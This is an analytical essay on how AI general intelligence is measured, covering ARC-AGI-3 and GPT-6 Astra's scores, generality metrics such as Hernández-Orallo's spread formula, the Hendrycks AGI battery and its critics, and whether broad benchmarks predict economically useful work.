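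Testing on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games can't reveal domain-specific overfitting, because an agent trained on similar games would do well on them too. To detect it, testers have to run the frozen system in a different kind of environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this with several versions of a harness based on Codex, running each one unmodified in a range of environments. In ARC-AGI-3, it examines how much ready-made procedures still help once an agent has general-purpose tools and the relevant information about a game. The paper follows work by Bandel and colleagues, who compared five agent designs on six benchmarks without customising any design for a particular benchmark.

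The same method offers some evidence about GPT-6 Astra itself. OpenAI had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for months when it released Astra, so the model's score of 99.9% alone can't show whether it would cope with other kinds of games. DiG-bench appeared in August 2026, only weeks before Astra, so OpenAI had little time to prepare for it. In a basic harness and at maximum effort, Astra won 19 of the benchmark's 21 public games. Its skill at working out hidden rules evidently extends beyond coloured grids, at least to other computer games.

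## What a broad score measures

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model can work out unfamiliar games very efficiently. Researchers disagree about what else such a score shows. Some doubt that unfamiliar puzzles are the right test and would rather measure how many useful tasks a system can do, how evenly it succeeds across them, or how closely its abilities match a person's. The same systems can rank differently on these measures.

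### New tasks and known experience

Chollet proposes using tasks that are new to both the system and its makers, and accounting for what the system already knew and how much it practised.

One reply is that nobody can do this properly for a commercial model, because testers do not know its training data. Another is that most users don't care where a skill came from. A model that books hotels well because it was trained on a million bookings is still useful to them.

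Chollet would accept practised skill as a measure when users can list their tasks in advance, so the dispute is about users who cannot, for whom practised skill is a poor guide. A puzzle test is a better guide for them only if success at unfamiliar puzzles carries over to unfamiliar work, and that has to be checked.

### Breadth instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs instead of asking how intelligent it is. Of the three assumptions they find in intelligence tests, they keep the one that a system should handle many tasks. They drop the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that a single underlying trait explains success.

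One illustration describes three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a general "athletic intelligence", which cannot meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. The third succeeds by optimising average performance over all three sports. But the third engineer knew about polo from the start, so the example gives no reason to expect the resulting robot to cope with a fourth sport.

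Dhar and colleagues conclude from two plots that intelligence benchmarks predict practical performance poorly. One compares models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. The other shows scores for question answering, extracting items from text, and coding.

The plots do not establish this. Dhar and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and they mainly observe that a model with a higher ARC score is not necessarily better on LMArena. That would be true even if the two scores were strongly related. If two sets of normally distributed scores had a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of all pairs of models would still rank in opposite orders on the two tests. LMArena is also an odd proxy for practical work, since people may prefer an answer for its tone.

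The research group Epoch AI found that 17 benchmarks ranked models fairly similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The correlations therefore give little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

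Dhar and colleagues' positive proposal is better supported. They show that averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √n, so a score from 100 tasks has roughly a tenth of the error of a score from one. This requires the tasks to be a random sample of those the system will face, such as a travel company could draw from last year's bookings. Tasks that no one has thought of can't be sampled.

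They also use "generality" to mean success across tasks, however the system achieves it. A system that succeeded at every task on the list because it had practised them all would count as fully general. Their measure therefore suits a buyer who knows what mix of work the system will do, but it doesn't answer Chollet's question about unforeseen tasks.

### Evenness at each level of difficulty

An average score can hide large differences in success between tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2019) defined a general agent in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks. By this definition, an agent that fails everything is as general as one that passes everything, so testers have to report ability separately from generality.

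Evenness across tasks is hard to measure using variance. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although the first agent's scores are just double the second's. On tasks that an agent can only pass or fail, the variance depends entirely on the pass rate, so it adds no information beyond the average.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, solved this problem by bringing in difficulty. In their sense, an agent is general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond it. A specialist solves some hard tasks while failing others that are easier. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, then:

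Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, starting from zero difficulty. Spread is zero when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, and it grows when the agent solves harder tasks but fails some easier ones.

Suppose that a test has tasks of every difficulty from 0 to 10:

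| Invented agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to 3, half from 3 to 5, nothing harder | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Patchy | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0.2 |

For the steady agent, the integral of h · ψ(h) is 8.5, so the spread is √(17 − 16) = 1. The patchy agent is more capable, but the steady one is five times as general. The steady agent is also easier to rely on, because a user who knows that a task's difficulty is 2 can tell that the agent will solve it.

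Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found the same contrast in a test where the solver completes a series of letters. A program called repdiff, which looks for arithmetic progressions, was more capable than one of the human participants but less general. It solved some difficult series that fitted its pattern but failed simple ones that did not. Failing easy tasks can therefore be a sign that an agent relies on a narrow heuristic.

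The metric depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Among 419 programs that classified iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general by one measure of difficulty and a different kind of program by another. The metric also does not account for practice, so an agent that had memorised every easy task and no hard ones would have a spread of zero. To learn anything about broad generalisation, testers would have to apply the metric to tasks the agent had not practised.

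Dhar and colleagues adopt this idea but use a different formula for spread, S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. Their version penalises capability. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets an S² of 0.67, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets 5.33, so the second counts as less general even though it solves all the same tasks and harder ones. The original formula gives both a spread of zero.

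### A battery modelled on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from people, as the only existing example of general intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its battery covers ten domains, worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that Chollet compared with his own scale. The last column gives alternative weights from a critic, Brett Reynolds.

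| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
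| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100 |

The scores are too old to describe current models, but they show how the battery works. Its main advantage is that it shows which abilities are responsible for a low total. GPT-5 could do mathematics as well as an educated adult but scored zero for storing new information over the long term. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions when the old ones become familiar.

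*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the battery requires coverage of many domains but not transfer to novel conditions, so its breadth is different from broad generalisation. Only the reasoning domain mainly tests problems that a system can't solve with learned habits, and it accounts for 7 of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4. A developer could raise most of the other scores by training on more material.

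In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage earns nine points for its speed, even though it cannot build on experience. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more central to human intelligence, and offers the figures in the table as an illustration.

Reynolds's weights do not fix the problem he describes. Memory storage counts for 7 points instead of 10, so a model that can't store anything loses less. GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30.

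*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average because it lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would address this problem more directly, but it would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a model with so many other abilities, so the profile of ten scores is more useful than any total.

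Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a model only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score was misleading. A delay alone should not lower the score of a model whose weights stay the same. But a later test can show whether the model has kept anything it learned in the first session, which most benchmarks do not check.

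Reynolds proposes separate measures of whether a model keeps what it learns, whether it corrects its errors, and whether its profile of strengths stays the same under changed conditions. The profile measure uses the correlation between the old and new scores, which would still be perfect if every score fell by half. Testers would therefore also have to report the size of the drop.

It is also unclear how many separate abilities language models have. Their scores show the kind of correlations from which psychologists derived *g*, although Chollet had warned that *g* might not appear in machines. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models.

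A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't reveal an ability that all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model scored zero, storage would contribute nothing to the correlations, and the general factor could be strong even though every model had a serious gap.

### Distance as a matter of degree

In *Does "generalization" generalize?* (2026), the blogger shash42 describes generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, and rejects the idea that a task is either inside or outside what the system has learned. Language models answer correctly when a question has new wording or a spelling mistake, and they often cope with new combinations of familiar material, but they do worse as questions get further from what they have seen.

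A local score and a broad score may not show how an agent's success declines as tasks become less familiar. Suppose that two agents each pass 90% of a local test and 40% of a broad one. The first agent's success declines gradually, while the second's drops to 40% as soon as anything important changes and stays there. A user who expects small changes would do better with the first agent, but couldn't identify it from the two scores.

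shash42 adds that developers can now train a model for any kind of task they can describe, even without the exact questions. Fixed benchmarks are therefore "dead", and so are those that regularly add new questions of the same kind. Only a test whose tasks keep changing unpredictably would stay hard to prepare for. This is close to Chollet's condition that a system's makers must not be able to foresee the variation.

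Chollet could accept most of this, since his formula for generalisation difficulty already gives a continuous number. But testers can't calculate that number exactly, and the Mind2Web results suggest they can even misjudge which of two changes is larger.

Using two levels is a reasonable simplification when a tester can't measure distance, because the tester can still see whether scores drop between them. Adding a few levels in between would show more about where the drop occurs. *The Generalization Spectrum* uses five levels. The tester should also describe what changed at each level, because "broad" can mean anything from a bird's new target to a new kind of game.

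### The moving target

ARC Prize has released three versions of its benchmark and plans a fourth. To a sceptic, it looks as if the designers announce a harder test of general intelligence whenever a machine passes the current one. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting, and propose a fixed definition to solve this.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the test series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. ARC Prize replies that it never meant passing the tests to show that AI had reached AGI. The gap changes as AI improves, so the tests have to change too, but ARC Prize still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on a study of 458 people, also describes the benchmarks as tools for measuring the difference between human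 and AI learning.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Adding a second test doesn't change the definition of what is being tested, just as a doctor who orders another test after a clear first one hasn't changed the definition of health.

If designers look for tasks that people can manage and current models cannot, the first scores on a new test will be low however much models have improved in general. GPT-5.6's much lower score on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of the overall size of the gap between models and people. Scores from different versions also cannot be combined into a single measure of progress.

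The claim that a gap in efficient learning remains must also be open to refutation. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating its benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, in private games the system has not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra met the numerical part of that standard by scoring 100% on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. Anyone who still sees a gap needs other evidence, such as a new set of tasks that untrained people can do and the best models can't. If designers tried hard and found no such tasks, ARC Prize's argument for another version would fail.

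### Whether broad scores predict useful work

ARC Prize also makes a stronger claim for its benchmarks. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that the earlier versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs", including reasoning models and coding agents. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to precisely identify the arrival of fluid reasoning in frontier AI. In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI-3 games require the same abilities as real-world tasks, such as planning and adapting to something new.

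The timing fits, since o3's high ARC score in December 2024 came before coding agents became widely useful in 2025. But these are only a few events, and ARC Prize interpreted them afterwards. They do not show that a current model with a higher ARC score than another will be better at unfamiliar work.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran a related test on a July 2026 leaderboard of 12 benchmarks. Four of them imitate paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and a benchmark of banking tasks. The other eight cover abilities such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. For 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, Zhu hid the scores on one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks.

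A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden score, so it captured most of what a work benchmark measured. Three statistical factors, which allow for different kinds of strength, explained 81%. The factors did slightly better than the average with the methods that predicted best, but worse with another family of methods.

Some of this success reflects general progress over time. Zhu could explain 46% of the variance from the models' release dates and scale alone. Buyers usually choose between models of about the same age, and an average is probably a weaker guide to that choice than the 77% figure suggests. The 11 benchmarks also included the other three work benchmarks, so Zhu did not test how well academic scores alone predict work scores.

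ARC was not among the 12 benchmarks, so Zhu's result supports a broad average, the kind Dhar and colleagues favour, more than it supports a puzzle test. It also weakens their case against general measures, because a single index was a good predictor of results on fairly practical tasks.

A test that resembles the job may still predict performance on it better than a broad test does. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated separate benchmarks for different occupations. Scores on these benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

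Both studies predict one benchmark from others, and even a benchmark of professional tasks leaves out much of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. An accountant, for example, also has to find out which figures are missing and whom to ask.

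Agents that do well on other benchmarks can still fail at long tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains over 1,000 tasks from real workflows, collected with the help of more than 250 industry experts. In June 2026, agents fully completed fewer than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier on average. Newer models may do much better. The figure is also low partly because the scoring is strict, and one mistake can make an agent fail a long task.

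Broad benchmarks can also be unrepresentative of human work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human work and found that the benchmarks concentrate on areas other than those where most labour and economic value lie. An agent could do well on all these benchmarks and still be untested in most occupations.

Researchers could test ARC Prize's claim directly by giving unfamiliar assignments from real employers to models released at about the same time. If ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that matters at work, adding its scores to an average of ordinary benchmarks should predict the results better than the average alone. The improvement should be largest for assignments least like anything the models were trained on.
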